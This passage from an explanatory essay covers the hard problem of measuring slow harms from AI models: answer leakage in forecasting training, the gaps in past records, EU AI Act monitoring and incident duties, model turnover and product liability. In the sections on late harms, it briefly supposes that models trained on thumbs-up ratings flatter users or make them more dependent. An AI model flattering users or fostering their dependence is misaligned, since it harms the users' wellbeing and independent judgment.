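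Training can also leak answers, because a model trained on the result of an election can make a good guess at who won the primaries. Developers could avoid this by presenting events in date order, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model would then have been trained on events up to shortly before each question, so it would practise only short-term forecasts. Chandak and colleagues trained with and without date order and found no notable difference, but most of their questions came from daily news and may not have needed long-term forecasts.

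### What past records leave out

The method's training questions can't cover a period longer than the time since the model's data ended, which is shorter for newer models. Practising ten-year forecasts in 2026 would require a model trained on nothing written after 2016. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of questions loses value as newer models arrive, since their training data may include the answers.

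For events up to 2028, Chandak and colleagues could check only whether the forecasts were consistent with one another. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2027 but a 30% chance by 2028. Training improved one measure of consistency by 44% and another by 19%. This suggests better reasoning, but consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

A more basic limit is that old records show only the results of what people did. This matters little for forecasting an election, because the model's answer doesn't change the vote, but it matters a lot for advice. The records can't show what would have happened if a bank had lent to the applicants it refused, or if doctors had given sepsis patients doses they rarely chose.

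News widens the gap because it mostly reports things that happen. Paleka and colleagues point out that journalists write less about a company after it closes, so questions made from news will rarely be about its later revenue. A slow harm that nobody has studied would produce no articles.

### Monitoring after release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or assess students. General chatbots and coding assistants usually aren't classed as high-risk. Under Article 72, companies that supply high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how they perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires these companies to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They generally have 15 days from learning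 of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most widespread cases.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the monitoring duties apply to very little. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

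Incident reporting suits harm that people can recognise as an event. A company must report once it has established a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one, which may take a day for a wrong drug dose. But a tutor that slightly weakens thousands of students' reasoning, or a chatbot that makes people a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier, produces no incident to report. The wider duty to collect performance data could cover such effects, but the Act doesn't require companies to keep a comparison group or measure a particular late outcome. American regulators can require both when they order a confirmatory drug trial.

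AI developers publish little about what happens to their users over long periods, and the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab lasted only four weeks. Companies may be keeping longer studies private. Google published its method for measuring ads blindness about four years after using the results to change its auction.

### When the model has already been replaced

Even a careful study can finish after the model it studied has been replaced. Qwen3, the model that Chandak and colleagues trained, came out in April 2025, and Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026. If a developer releases a model every six months and a harm takes two years to appear, four newer models will be out when the result arrives, and most of the original model's users will have moved from one release to the next. To measure the original model alone, the developer would have had to keep a holdback group of users on it.

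The result is still useful if the cause of the harm carried over to later models, as a reward signal often does. If training on thumbs-up ratings made users more dependent on the old model, training on the same signal could make users more dependent on the new one. But comparing the two models can't isolate the signal's effect, since many other things changed too.

A developer could instead train two versions of each release, one with the signal and one without, and keep each user in the same group as the releases change. After two years, the difference between the groups would show the signal's combined effect across all the releases. This would cost more, but the signal is usually added after the most expensive stage of training, so both versions could share that stage. Half of the users in the trial would also get models trained with a signal that the developer suspects is harmful.

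Tests carry over to new models more easily. Once a late result has shown that flattery in early conversations predicts harm, the developer can test every new model for flattery within hours. The test will lose value if developers train on it directly, and a new model may cause harm in ways the old one didn't.

Old conversations paired with their later outcomes can also become training data. This works best for facts that don't depend on who gave the advice, such as how long a laptop lasted. It works less well for judging new advice, because the records cover only the old model's advice. A newer model's training data may also include some of the outcomes, which is the leakage problem again.

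A company can be liable for a product it no longer sells. Kaley won her case long after the version of YouTube she first used had been replaced. The EU's new product liability law, for products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and lets people claim for up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The risk of such claims gives companies a reason to care about late harm even when their training doesn't measure it, though less so if they expect to be sold or bankrupt by then.

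People who sue also need evidence. The AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, but its activity logs for at least six months. Someone who discovers an injury in the twelfth year may still be able to sue, but there may be no record of what the system advised.
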